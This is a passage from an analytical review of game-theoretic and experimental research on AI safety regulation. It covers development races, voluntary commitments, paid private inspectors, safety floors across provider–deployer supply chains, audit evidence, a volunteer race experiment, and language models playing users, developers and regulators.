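Rewards avoid over-regulation, but they are weaker. They help only if they speed up the team that receives them more than they slow the team that gives them. With the same figures of 0.3 and 1, the bound falls to 0.62. Teams that give rewards never last long, because safe teams that accept rewards but give none do better and replace them. Unsafe teams then replace those safe teams, and the cycle begins again. When the risk is low, this leaves unsafe teams in the majority, which is the better outcome for the teams.

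Han and colleagues therefore recommend sanctions where the risk is known to be high, as with new aircraft and medical products, and rewards where the risk is still unknown. That advice is reasonable for developers. The risk is less uncertain for travel agencies, because chatbots have already made enough mistakes for a regulator to start counting them, but agencies have few ways to slow each other down. Rewarding safer firms with speed may carry over better to agencies. If a filter or human approval delays replies and loses customers, a regulator could compensate firms that use it by letting them launch new services sooner.

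### Promises with penalties

A regulator that doesn't know the risk can leave the choice to the firms. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two teams that may promise each other to take precautions. The promise binds only if both make it. A team that promises and then cheats is slowed down as a penalty, but a team that refuses to promise can take risks without punishment.

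The trick is in how the teams that make promises treat those that refuse. They skip precautions too, so refusing gives no head start. Ignoring the small payoffs, and measuring earnings in shares of the prize per round, two teams that have promised earn 1/2 each. If either refuses, both earn (1 − *p_r*)*s*/2, where *p_r* is the risk of disaster. Promising therefore pays better if

*p_r* > 1 − 1/*s*,

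and this is exactly the risk above which teams are better off safe. Nobody has to estimate *p_r*, because teams that copy successful rivals end up on the right side of it. In the simulations, risk-taking prevailed when the risk was low and precautions prevailed when it was high, whereas sanctions without promises produced over-regulation in the first case or too little safety in the dilemma zone, depending on how strong they were.

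If punishing slows the punisher as much as it slows the cheat, some teams still promise safety and then ignore it. Some honest teams also leave the punishing to others to avoid being slowed themselves. Having an outside institution punish cheats removes that form of free riding, and Han and colleagues obtain similar results with this arrangement, though the institution still has to notice broken promises.

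The main difficulty for deployers is detecting broken promises. An agency whose clients check only for a written policy can easily make a promise and break it in private, like the cheating teams. A trade association could write test attacks into its agreement and publish the results. Retaliating by dropping one's own precautions is unattractive, since an agency that switches off its filter because a rival refused to sign endangers its own customers. Han and colleagues report similar safety levels in a variant where teams that promise stay safe with everyone, so retaliation may not be essential.

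Firms would also promise only measures that serve their own interests, so agencies would have no reason to promise one that costs the industry more than it saves them, however much harm to travellers it prevents.

A voluntary commitment has to attract members as well as bind them. *Institutional Incentives for the Evolution of Committed Cooperation* (2021) compares an institution that rewards players for keeping a commitment with one that punishes them for breaking it. When the budget per player was large enough, rewards produced more cooperation than punishment. Higher costs of joining reduced cooperation under both. An industry code that relies only on penalties may therefore attract few members, and those may be the firms that already complied.

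In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two equally advanced developers both pause if they are only slightly ahead of safety research, and both race if they are far ahead. A promise to slow down may therefore be easier for them to keep early on, while that lead is small.

### Paying private inspectors

A government that can't inspect every firm could license private companies to do it. In this arrangement, called a *regulatory market*, the government sets safety targets, each AI firm must hire a private regulator, and the regulators compete for customers. Bova, Di Stefano and Han ask in *Both Eyes Open* (2023) how the government should pay the regulators.

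In their model, a private regulator can be careful, which costs it 1 more, or careless. In the main example a careful one catches an unsafe firm 60% of the time and a careless one never does. Firms see which kind they have before deciding how to behave. The government has 1.2 to spend per firm, and there are two ways to spend it:

- A *bounty incentive* pays the regulator for each unsafe firm it catches.
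- A *vigilant incentive* pays the regulator every time, unless the government finds that it missed an unsafe firm.

The regulator's earnings are then:

| How firms behave | Bounty, careful | Bounty, careless | Vigilant, careful | Vigilant, careless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the regulator is careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

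The bounty fails to keep regulators careful, although it looks efficient because the government pays only for results. A careful regulator deters firms from being unsafe, so it has no one to catch and doesn't recover the cost of being careful. Regulators learn to be careless, and firms in the dilemma zone stay unsafe. The vigilant incentive pays for deterrence, so a careful regulator ends up better off when firms respond to it. The payment has to exceed the extra cost of being careful, so 1.2 works and anything below 1 would not.

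In the top row, where firms are always safe, a careless regulator earns 1.2 and a careful one 0.2, so regulators can become complacent and some firms go back to being unsafe. Bova and colleagues find that, for this reason, not all regulators in the dilemma zone end up careful.

In the model, a government agency that catches offenders as often as the private regulators do and never relaxes removes the dilemma completely, but it also slows down firms whose risks are worth taking. Private regulators give up where firms are unsafe regardless, because they can't earn their payment, and this limits over-regulation. A detection rate of about 60% works best in the example, and a higher one makes firms too cautious.

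These conclusions depend on the assumed benefits of speed. Bova and colleagues illustrate them with language models that have a 50% risk of disaster and become available four times as fast without precautions. In that case they expect regulation to do mostly harm, since in their model a fourfold speed advantage justifies any risk up to 75%. Few people outside the firms would accept such a risk in exchange for speed. When Bova and colleagues add harm to outsiders equal to 20% of the benefit of having the technology early, regulatory markets do much better, and if the harm is large enough, over-regulation is no longer an important concern.

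The scheme also needs a government that can discover what a private regulator missed. Without independent checks, the vigilant incentive becomes a flat payment to every regulator, and careless regulators profit most. Bova and colleagues add that regulators might collude with the firms they inspect, and that firms may prefer to hire lenient regulators. The scheme would be harder to apply to deployers, because rechecking thousands of small agencies is much harder than rechecking a few large developers.

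### When weak incentives fail from every starting point

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinated Incentives in AI-Generated Misinformation Governance*, model three populations. AI companies produce accurate or false content, users rely on it or ignore it, and government regulators intervene or do nothing. A regulator that intervenes pays a reward to companies with accurate content and fines the others. The fine is a multiple of the reward. All three follow replicator dynamics.

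Li and colleagues ran the model from 64 starting combinations, with each population's share at 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%. When the reward and the fine were both 1 or both 2, every run ended with false content, no users and active regulators. When the fine was ten times the reward, the system reached an outcome with accurate content that people use.

The equations explain why no starting point helped. With the paper's numbers, the advantage of producing accurate content is

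6*y* + *z*(reward + fine) − 10,

where *y* is the share of users who rely on the content and *z* is the share of regulators who intervene. The 10 is the cost of accuracy. Even with every user and every regulator on board, a reward of 2 and a fine of 2 bring the total only to zero, so accurate content can never gain ground. With a reward of 1 and a fine of 10, regulators alone are enough.

The 64 runs did not cover a range between those settings, where the reward and fine add up to between 4 and 10. Both outcomes are stable in that range, so the market's starting point determines which one it reaches, as in the tipping market. A government could then use strong incentives at first and weaken them once users had come back. It could not remove them entirely, because accuracy costs a company 10 and users' trust is worth only 6 to it.

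Li and colleagues conclude that neither rewards nor fines are enough alone and that regulators should combine them. Their equations don't support this, because only the sum of the reward and the fine affects a company's choice. A fine of 11 with no reward would have the same effect as a reward of 1 and a fine of 10. The simulations can't test either one alone, because they set the fine as a multiple of the reward. The model also leaves out what the government pays in rewards and collects in fines, so it can't show whether rewards or fines are cheaper for the government.

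The model also assumes that the regulator always recognises false content. If the regulator caught only one false producer in five, a fine of 10 would deter as much as a fine of 2. With a reward of 1, the combined incentive would be 3, and accurate content would disappear whatever the starting point.

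## Safety rules for AI suppliers and the firms that use their models

Subsidies and fines make safety more profitable. A government can also require a minimum level of safety, called a *safety floor*. It must then decide whether the floor applies to the travel agency, the AI company that supplies the agency's model, or both.

Neither AI suppliers nor the firms that use their models can do all the safety work alone. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that a provider cannot foresee risks that arise only after a deployer connects the model to its own tools, so some of the work has to happen in deployment. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), the firms that use a model know best what they will do with it, but they may not know about weaknesses found earlier in the supply chain. The EU's AI Act therefore divides its duties among model providers, system providers and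 deployers.

Safety rules for firms that deploy AI may or may not work, depending on how the AI provider reacts, and two economic models lead to opposite conclusions. One argument for regulating these firms is that the harm happens there.

### How a weak floor can backfire

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a provider and a *specialist*, a firm that adapts the provider's model to a particular use. A travel agency that trains a rented chatbot on its own bookings is a specialist in this sense. The game runs in four steps:

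1. The regulator announces its floors.
2. The provider and the specialist agree on how to split the product's revenue.
3. The provider brings the model to a safety level *x*, which costs it *x*².
4. The specialist adds *y*, which costs it *y*². The product then earns revenue equal to its final safety, *x* + *y*.

The squares mean that each further step in safety costs more than the one before. Either firm can walk away, in which case both earn nothing. If they split the revenue equally, then

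provider's earnings = (*x* + *y*)/2 − *x*²

specialist's earnings = (*x* + *y*)/2 − *y*².

Each firm receives half of the revenue from any safety it adds, so it stops when adding more would cost it more than its half. Both firms stop at 0.25, so the product has a safety of 0.5 and each firm earns 0.1875.

The specialist adds 0.25 whatever the provider has done. If the provider did nothing, the product would reach only 0.25 and the provider would lose revenue, so it contributes too.

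If the regulator requires only the specialist to reach 0.4, the floor is below the product's current safety of 0.5. But the provider can now earn 0.2 instead of 0.1875 by investing nothing and leaving the specialist to reach 0.4 alone. The specialist earns only 0.04, but it complies because it would earn nothing by walking away. The product's safety falls to 0.4. A floor *backfires* when it leaves the final product less safe than it would be with no rule.

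The provider gains from this switch whenever the floor is above 0.375, so every floor between 0.375 and 0.5 backfires. A floor below 0.375 changes nothing, and one above 0.5 raises safety. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak floor backfires however the firms split the revenue, as long as both get a share. The range of floors that backfire is narrower when the provider's share is small. If the provider keeps a fifth of the revenue, only floors between 0.45 and 0.5 backfire.

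The firms can also soften the effect, because they agree on the split after the regulator has announced the floor. Suppose they pick the split that maximises their joint earnings. With a floor of 0.4, they would cut the provider's share to 40% so that it no longer gains by doing nothing, and safety would stay at 0.5. With a floor of 0.49, they earn more together by giving the provider about 88% of the revenue instead. The specialist can then afford only half of the work, and the provider has to do the other half to keep the specialist in business. Safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49. By the same formulas, when firms choose the split this way, a floor lowers safety only if it is between about 0.44 and 0.5, and never by more than about 12%.

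A safety rule can reduce safety more at firms it doesn't cover than at firms it does. Suppose one provider supplies a bank and a travel agency on the same terms as above. Because it earns revenue from both, it invests 0.5 in safety. Each customer adds 0.25, so both chatbots reach a safety level of 0.75. If a regulator sets a floor of 0.7 for the bank only, the provider earns more by cutting its investment to 0.25. The bank then adds 0.45 to reach the floor, while the agency still adds 0.25 and its chatbot falls to 0.5.

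In a larger example from Laufer and colleagues, products have a level of performance as well as safety, and one provider supplies three specialists. A safety floor of 1.2 on the specialists alone makes two of the three products less safe and lowers their total safety. Since a floor can backfire only if it lies below the safety a product would have reached anyway, those two products must have been above 1.2 without it.

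Adding a floor of 0.8 on the provider prevents this. The least safe product still improves, the other two are no worse than they were without a rule, and performance does not fall. A floor on the provider alone improves all three products slightly.

Another condition for a minimum safety requirement to backfire is that the market already rewards safety. If customers pay nothing extra for safety, neither the supplier nor the firm using its model invests in it without a rule, so the requirement has no investment to reduce. This is probably true of a filter that customers cannot see.

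### Why both firms can gain from floors

Without a rule, each firm pays the whole cost of the safety it adds but receives half the revenue. Each therefore free rides on the other's investment in their shared product, and invests only half of the 0.5 that would maximise their joint earnings.

With equal shares, the formulas give these results:

| Floor | Provider invests | Specialist adds | Final safety | Provider earns | Specialist earns |
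|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Specialist 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Specialist 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Provider 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Provider 0.5, specialist 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

When the floors bind both firms, safety doubles and both earn more than they would without a rule. A mutual promise to invest 0.5 would not achieve this, because once the provider had invested, the specialist could add only 0.25 and earn 0.31, instead of the 0.25 it would earn by keeping its promise. The provider would then be left with 0.13. The rule works as a *commitment device* because it guarantees each firm that the other will do its share. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason companies sometimes call for regulation of their own industry.

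A strict minimum safety standard for the specialist alone is just as safe, but the provider takes all the profit. The provider invests just enough to keep the specialist in the deal. A small agency under such a rule could reasonably complain that it was paying for the provider's safety work.

Laufer and colleagues also solved 49,686 versions of the game with performance included, varying the floors and the revenue split. They found that floors could backfire under all three bargaining rules they tried, but only when the floors were just below 0.5 and fell mainly on the specialist. The firms jointly earned the most with the floors in the last row of the table.

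The analysis also covers a case where safety and performance interfere with each other, so a firm that works on both pays extra. In that case, a minimum safety standard for the specialist alone leads the provider to work only on performance and leave safety to the specialist. This would matter for an agency that rents a fast, capable model and has to add filters and human approval that slow it down.

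### Floors in Tsoy's supply chain

Tsoy asks the same question about the travel agencies that rent a chatbot from one provider, and finds no backfiring. In Tsoy's model, each agency has a target for safety training and collects enough examples to make up any shortfall left by the provider's. The table applies Tsoy's formulas to the illustrative figures used earlier, with safety again measured in examples of the agency's own kind.

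| Agencies | Floor | Provider's examples are worth | Each agency adds | Total per chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | None | 12.5 | 15.2 | 27.7 |
| 5 | Agencies 20 | 12.5 | 15.2 | 27.7 |
| 5 | Agencies 40 | 12.5 | 27.5 | 40 |
| 5 | Provider 20 | 20 | 7.7 | 27.7 |
| 5 | Provider 30 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 10 | None | 22.4 | 0 | 22.4 |
| 10 | Agencies 30 | 25 | 5 | 30 |

A minimum safety requirement below the agencies' target of 27.7 has no effect on safety, whether it applies to the AI supplier or the firm using the model. A higher minimum raises total safety. Tsoy proves that neither kind of minimum lowers it.

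With ten agencies, requiring them to reach at least 30 leads the provider to raise its contribution from 22.4 to 25, because the agencies will pay more for a model that saves them some of the collecting. In the model of Laufer and colleagues, however, a minimum requirement for the specialist can lead the provider to contribute less.

A floor can be worthwhile even if it leaves safety unchanged. With five agencies, a floor of 25 would raise the provider to the level that maximises industry profit, which earlier took a subsidy. The provider would be worse off, because the extra work would cost it more than it recovers in fees.

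Strict floors have a different drawback. Suppose a perfectly trained chatbot would save an agency half as much per sale as it would lose to avoidable accidents with an almost untrained one. With five agencies, a floor above about 126 examples would then use up so much of the saving that the provider could not cover its costs, and the agencies would go back to working without AI. That might be the right outcome for a dangerous product, but Tsoy warns that strict floors could also slow the adoption of useful ones.

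Fines and subsidies can raise safety in Tsoy's model too, but fines reduce the firms' profits and subsidies use public money.

In an appendix, Tsoy models a provider that is also liable for accidents. If the regulator only moves part of the existing liability from the agencies to the provider, the provider raises its fee to cover the risk and nothing else changes. Adding new liability raises the return on preventing accidents, but it also makes the chatbot less profitable, which reduces what everyone spends on safety. The first effect is larger if training can prevent most of these accidents.

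*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes a different view of who should be liable. It applies a standard result from the economics of accident law that when several parties can each reduce a harm, any party that faces no liability has too little incentive to prevent it. In its example, an employee who approves an AI's last step can be blamed for the outcome, but the designer of the memory system that caused the error cannot.

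Tsoy's result avoids this problem because, in the appendix, the provider and each agency negotiate the agency's safety spending together with the fee. A large airline might get such a contract, but a small agency that accepts a provider's standard terms would not, and where the law places the liability probably matters for that agency.

### What the disagreement rests on

Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues using stylised quadratic costs and not modelling competition or bargaining directly. These three modelling choices don't matter equally.

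Tsoy's agencies aim for a fixed total because they pay the same price for every example. Without a floor, the specialist in the other model adds the same amount even if the provider cuts back. A floor forces the specialist to make up the shortfall, and the provider exploits this. Tsoy's agencies make up the shortfall even without a floor, so a weak floor gives the provider no new opportunity.

The timing of the bargaining probably matters most. In the model of Laufer and colleagues, the firms fix the revenue split before anyone invests, so a provider that cuts back keeps its percentage and leaves the specialist to pay for the extra work. In Tsoy's model, the firms set the fee after the provider has invested, so an agency that has to do more of the work itself pays less for the model.

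One can check this by keeping the quadratic costs and the single specialist and replacing only the revenue split with a flat fee like Tsoy's. Suppose the provider invests first and then receives half of what the model is worth to the specialist. Without a rule, the provider invests 0.25 and the specialist adds 0.5, for a total of 0.75. A floor on the specialist below 0.75 changes nothing, while a floor of 0.9 raises the provider's investment to 0.3 and the specialist's to 0.6. The floor no longer backfires, although the costs are still quadratic.

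Changing only the costs doesn't have the same effect. If Tsoy's agencies paid a fixed share of revenue instead of a fee, the floor could backfire again in markets like the one with ten agencies, where the provider does all the safety work. The provider could stop doing that work because the floor would require the agencies to do it.

Competition isn't needed to explain the difference, since the flat fee prevents backfiring even with only one specialist. But competition does affect the size of the agencies' target, and therefore which floors have any effect.

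Which economic model fits better depends on how deployers pay for AI. A travel agency that rents a finished AI model by the token is closer to Tsoy's case, provided the price reflects how much safety work users still have to do. A hospital group that signs a long partnership with an AI company and agrees on revenue shares before the product exists is closer to the case described by Laufer and colleagues.

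Both models may leave out the provider's computing costs. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) notes that firms often train their versions of an AI model on the provider's computers, so the provider pays for more computing when they add more data. A floor that leads agencies to train more could therefore cost the provider money as well.

### When enforcement needs evidence

Laufer and colleagues and Tsoy both assume that a regulator can measure safety and catch every violation. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, by Florian Burnat and Brittany Davidson, instead assumes that a provider faces a penalty only if someone can prove that its system caused harm, and that the provider partly controls how easy that is to prove.

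The provider chooses its *auditability*, which is how far outsiders can inspect its system, and how much mitigation to do. The deployer sees both and decides how much to monitor. In the paper's worked example, harm has a probability of 0.6 without mitigation, and each unit of mitigation lowers it by one unit. The probability that evidence exists is

1 − e^(−(*t* + *m*)),

where *t* is auditability and *m* is monitoring. Buyers insist on an auditability of at least 0.2.

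The provider chooses a monitoring level of exactly 0.2, because more monitoring would cost money and make its own failures easier to prove. It then mitigates until the next step would cost more than it saves in expected penalties. If nobody monitored, the probability of evidence would be 0.18, the provider would choose a mitigation level of 0.18, and the probability of harm would be 0.42.

Monitoring improves on this because it produces evidence. It also gives the provider another reason to mitigate, since a deployer monitors a safer system less. But a deployer monitors only if it can act on what it finds, for example by demanding compensation or threatening to leave. Under the earlier formula for recoverable losses, a deployer with a switching cost of 9 can recover only a tenth of its losses.

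| Setting | Switching cost | Independent audit | Monitoring | Mitigation | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High lock-in | 9 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Portability | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Portability and audit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

*Portability* means the deployer can take its data, prompts and custom training to another provider. An *independent audit* raises the provider's risk of a penalty and does not depend on the deployer or on access that the provider grants.

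In this example, a mitigation of 0.60 would be best for society. Both with high lock-in and with portability alone, the provider fully meets the buyers' requirement but mitigates much less than 0.60. This is *proxy compliance*, which means meeting the visible requirement while doing less to reduce harm than would be best for society. It is similar to a deployer writing a policy and not enforcing it.

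The bottom row could overstate the effect of portability. An independent audit boost of about 0.42 eliminates harm at any level of lock-in, so a boost of 1 would have done so even with a switching cost of 9. Portability alone has a limited effect here, since the probability of harm would still be 0.21 with a switching cost of 0. An audit boost of only 0.2 would lower it to 0.19 even with a switching cost of 9.

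A stricter visible requirement also lowers the risk of harm. If buyers demanded an auditability of 0.4 instead of 0.2, the probability of harm under high lock-in would fall from 0.37 to 0.25. In this model, minimum requirements for documents and access therefore don't increase harm, provided they make harm easier to prove. Requirements that don't make it easier to prove would leave the provider's incentives unchanged.

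Burnat and Davidson consider two further remedies that do not depend on the deployer's monitoring. The first is a duty to report incidents, which gives the regulator evidence directly. If reporting carried the same maximum penalty as the evidence route, and a fifth of incidents reached the regulator in a usable form, it would have as much effect as an audit boost of 0.2. The second is liability for the harm itself, which would also work without separate evidence from inspections, though a victim would still have to show what caused the harm.

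Audits can fail in the same way as documentation. Burnat and Davidson warn that auditors and the companies they inspect may share an interest in looking rigorous, and an audit done for appearances adds little to the provider's risk. Their model covers one provider over one period and gives the deployer no way to reduce harm itself, such as by filtering. An agency with a good filter depends less on its provider's mitigation than the model implies. The figures are illustrative, so the ranking of remedies is more informative than the sizes of their effects, and even the ranking could change with other values.

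### What would tell the models apart

None of these models has been fitted to data, but they make predictions that a researcher could check.

| Event | Laufer and colleagues | Tsoy |
|---|---|---|
| The provider releases a safer model | Deployers add as much safety of their own as before | Deployers cut their own work to match |
| A regulator sets a floor for deployers only | The provider's own safety work may fall | It stays the same or rises |
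| The same floor applies to a product already above it | The product may drop to the floor | The product does not change |

The first row can be tested without a new law, since providers release new models all the time. A researcher could ask agencies for their spending on safety training before and after a release, and test the base model and the finished chatbots on the same awkward questions. If the base model improves by 5 units and the chatbots don't improve, the agencies are aiming for a target level of safety, as in Tsoy's model. If the chatbots also improve by 5 units, the agencies are adding a fixed amount of safety.

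A rule has backfired if products that were well above its minimum safety level drop to that level after it takes effect, while the provider's base model gets worse. Improvement among the least safe products proves little, because it would happen in both theoretical models. A drop in safety among deployers that the rule doesn't cover would be another warning sign, since a provider usually sells the same model to many industries. Comparing contracts would also help, because backfiring should be more common where firms agreed on revenue shares in advance than where they pay a fee for a finished model.

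Burnat and Davidson propose testing two predictions. The first is that as deployers become more dependent on one provider, documentation will stay the same while monitoring falls and incidents rise. The second is that when outsiders gain independent access, the gap between the performance providers report and what others measure will narrow. Researchers could compare industries that adopted purchasing requirements at different times, or follow deployers that moved from one provider to another. To measure dependence, they could count the custom-trained models and provider-specific tools that a deployer would have to rebuild if it switched providers.

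Monitoring alone would be a poor measure of whether safety rules work. In the worked example, deployers do almost no monitoring when lock-in is high and none when harm has disappeared. A researcher who found that deployers had stopped monitoring would need to know the rate of harm to tell which case applied.

Lock-in isn't randomly distributed either. Hospitals may find it harder than travel agencies to switch providers and may also be more exposed to serious harm, so a researcher who simply compared the two could blame lock-in for accidents with other causes. Burnat and Davidson make the same point about their proposed measures and call for careful research designs.

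It may also be hard to observe both ends of the chain. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), an empirical study of the chain's structure, describes an "accountability horizon", meaning that firms can see little beyond the companies they have contracts with. An agency can report what it spends on its own chatbot but may not know whether its provider has cut back, so a survey of deployers alone could miss backfiring.

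## Experiments with people and simulated firms

The race model predicts how firms will behave if they respond to payoffs, but the people who run firms may respond to something else. Some researchers have tested such predictions by paying volunteers to race each other. Others have had language models play firms, users and regulators.

### A race between volunteers

In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, two strangers each played a company in a technology race. In every round, both chose at the same time whether to develop safely or unsafely. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe one moved them a step and a half. Each round also paid a small amount, in units of the experiment's own currency:

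| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| A safe player earns | 1 | 0.6 |
| An unsafe player earns | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player with the most steps won 100 units, or each player got 50 if they tied. Only a player who won or tied could then suffer a setback, losing everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, someone who was unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of a setback.

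The participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. Each received £2 for about 20 minutes, plus £2 per 100 units. Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions that 338 people made from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Participants | Each earns if both are always safe | Each earns if both are always unsafe | Unsafe choices observed |
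|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 59 | 61.2 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 59 | 27.2 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 59 | 6.8 | 56.4% |

At a maximum risk of 90%, two players who were always safe could expect to earn nearly nine times as much as two who were always unsafe, but participants still chose the unsafe option more than half the time. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would choose the safe option more often at 90% than at 60%. The results don't support this, though judging by the spread of the data, the true difference could still be about six percentage points in either direction.

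People were less safe when the maximum was only 10%, but the evidence for this is weak. The difference from each of the other groups is barely significant (*p* = 0.049) in a test that treats the two players in a race as independent, although each was reacting to the other. The difference is not statistically significant in a regression that accounts for this and for differences in age, sex and nationality. The researchers also added the 10% group after seeing the first results, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group.

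### What the players responded to

Fernández Domingos and Han used regressions to estimate how much several factors changed the odds of an unsafe choice. An odds multiplier of 2 means that the odds double, and a multiplier of 1 means no change. These are the estimates from their fullest version, with approximate 95% intervals calculated from the standard errors:

| Factor | Estimate (standard error) | Odds multiplied by |
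|---|---|---|
| Rival was unsafe in the last round | 0.607 (0.192) | 1.83 (1.26 to 2.67) |
| Player is one step further ahead | −0.296 (0.149) | 0.74 (0.56 to 1.00) |
| Player was unsafe in the first round | 0.217 (0.116) | 1.24 (0.99 to 1.56) |
| Maximum risk is 90% instead of 10% | −0.191 (0.155) | 0.83 (0.61 to 1.12) |
| Player chose a riskier gamble beforehand | −0.023 (0.031) | 0.98 (0.92 to 1.04) |

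The first two rows cover players who had just made a safe choice, and the second row includes only those whose rival had also been safe.

The rival's last move is the clearest influence. In a regression without interactions between the factors, the odds of a player being unsafe are 2.4 times as high after an unsafe move by the rival as after a safe one. A player who would be unsafe half the time after a safe move would be unsafe 70% of the time after an unsafe one. However, if both players in a pair like taking risks, each one's choices will predict the other's even if neither is responding. The preregistered analysis removes some of this correlation by giving every pair its own baseline. The estimate then falls to 0.282, with a standard error of 0.148, so the evidence for a response to the rival becomes borderline.

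The evidence that falling behind makes people unsafe is weaker still, although that claim is in the paper's title. In the table, a player one step further behind has about a third higher odds of being unsafe, but only if both players were safe in the last round. Among players who were unsafe in the last round, those further ahead are slightly more likely to be unsafe again. This is hard to interpret, because people who like taking risks get ahead by taking them. Fernández Domingos and Han describe these findings as exploratory and warn that the regressions show associations, not causes. The regressions also leave most of the variation in people's choices unexplained.

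Every group in the experiment had a rival and the same prize, and no participants developed alone for comparison, so the experiment can't show how much of the risk-taking came from competition. The results do suggest that a larger threatened loss may change behaviour less than a model would predict, which matters to a regulator deciding how large to make a fine.

For deployers, the most important difference is that the players could see their rival's choice, earnings, risk and progress after each round. A travel agency can see how fast a rival's chatbot replies but not whether it has a filter, so if firms respond to their rivals as the players may have done, they would copy visible shortcuts more readily than hidden ones. The players were also risking their own £2, while a manager risks an employer's money and perhaps their own job. No customer could be hurt in the game, and a player who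 lost the race was safe from setbacks, whereas a small agency's chatbot can give disastrous advice even if the agency hasn't beaten its rivals.

### Fitting strategies to the choices

The race model usually assumes that teams follow simple strategies. Fernández Domingos and Han compared their results with four: always be safe, always be unsafe, start safe and then copy the rival's last move, or start unsafe and then copy. The fitting took three steps:

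1. They worked out what each strategy would earn against each of the others. For pairings that involved copying, they simulated 10,000 races.
2. They put the strategies into a model population of 100 players, who imitate higher earners under the Fermi rule and sometimes switch at random.
3. They calculated how often this population would be unsafe at each level of risk, and looked for the strength of imitation that best matched the median player in the three groups.

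The model matched people's choices best with the weak imitation mentioned earlier, *β* = 0.01. With much stronger imitation, *β* = 2, it predicts almost no unsafe choices at a maximum risk of 90%, which is far from what people did.

The fit is weaker evidence for the four strategies than it may seem. An even mixture of them would be unsafe exactly half the time, because each has a mirror image that swaps safe and unsafe. A model with weak imitation therefore starts close to the observed 56% to 64%, and it has only three medians to match. The researchers also didn't work out which strategy each participant was using, so nobody knows how many were copying.

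In the model, the rules of the race can make an odd strategy the best one. When the maximum risk is 90%, the best strategy is to start safe and then copy the rival. Against an unsafe rival, a player who does this stays half a step behind for the whole race, and so loses the prize but never faces a setback.

### Language models as users, developers and regulators

Recruiting managers for experiments is harder than recruiting volunteers, so some researchers use large language models instead. They describe a situation to the model, tell it which part to play and record its choices. Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues did this with OpenAI's GPT-4o and Mistral Large in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025).

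In each game, three copies of the same model played a user, a developer and a regulator. The user adopts or refuses an AI system, the developer makes it safe or unsafe, and the regulator enforces the rules or doesn't. A safe system is worth 4 to the user, and an unsafe one is worth 0.8 in some games and −0.4 in others. The developer earns 4 if the user adopts the system, loses 0.5 if it makes the system safe, and loses 1.5 if the regulator punishes it. The regulator also earns 4 if the user adopts the system, and loses either 0.5 or 5 if it enforces the rules.

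If users can't see how well a regulator does its job, enforcement brings the regulator no extra users, so the usual prediction is that it does nothing and the developer saves the cost of safety. If users can see the regulator's record and adopt only when it is good, the prediction is that cheap enforcement will lead to safe AI that people use. The language models often did something else:

| Setting | Game theory | GPT-4o | Mistral Large |
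|---|---|---|---|
| Record hidden, enforcement costs 5 | Users adopt unsafe AI, and regulators are lax | Users mostly refuse, and developers vary | Users adopt safe AI, and regulators are strict |
| Record visible, enforcement costs 0.5 | Users adopt safe AI, and regulators are strict | As predicted | Users refuse unsafe AI, and regulators are lax |
| Record visible, enforcement costs 5 | Users don't use AI, which is unsafe, and regulators are lax | Users mostly adopt safe AI, and regulators are strict | As predicted |

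Showing users the regulator's record led GPT-4o towards safe AI and Mistral Large away from it. Over ten consecutive rounds without a visible record, GPT-4o's developers started out mostly safe and its regulators mostly strict, but both became less so. With Mistral Large, safety and enforcement dipped and then recovered.

Buscemi and colleagues hypothesize that the models combine the payoffs with what they learned in training about the public's distrust of AI. Alternatively, the models may not have worked out the payoffs. When enforcement cost 5 and users couldn't see the regulator's record, the users played by GPT-4o mostly refused AI even when an unsafe system was worth 0.8 to them. Refusing was worth 0, so adopting was better whatever the other players did.

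*Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025), a companion study, adds a commentator who can investigate either developers or regulators. The same two language models, playing users, now always adopted AI when an unsafe system was worth 0.8. Commentators investigated when the reward to their reputation was large enough. When they investigated developers, regulators never enforced the rules and most developers were safe, as theory predicts. When they investigated regulators, the regulators were mostly lax, although theory predicts strict enforcement.

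The instructions may explain some of the odd results. They list the payoffs for all 16 combinations of choices but allow only the choice as an answer, so the model has no room to work through the payoffs. They also label the choices "Option A" and "Option B" without stating which is which. For three of the four roles, the text describes the choices in the opposite order from the labels. For example, it mentions refusing AI before adopting it, but the payoffs show that Option A is adopting. A model that matched Option A to the first choice described would have given the wrong label for its choice.

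Some evidence suggests that language models can stand in for people. *Generative Agent-Based Models for Complex Systems Research (2024)*, a review, describes a test with the *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. The agents' behaviour was consistent with people's 88% of the time when two separate agents played, and 50% of the time when one agent played both sides. But the ultimatum game is among the best-known experiments in economics, so a model's training data may include descriptions of how people play it. Buscemi and colleagues chose a game that isn't standard in the literature, and their two models disagreed.

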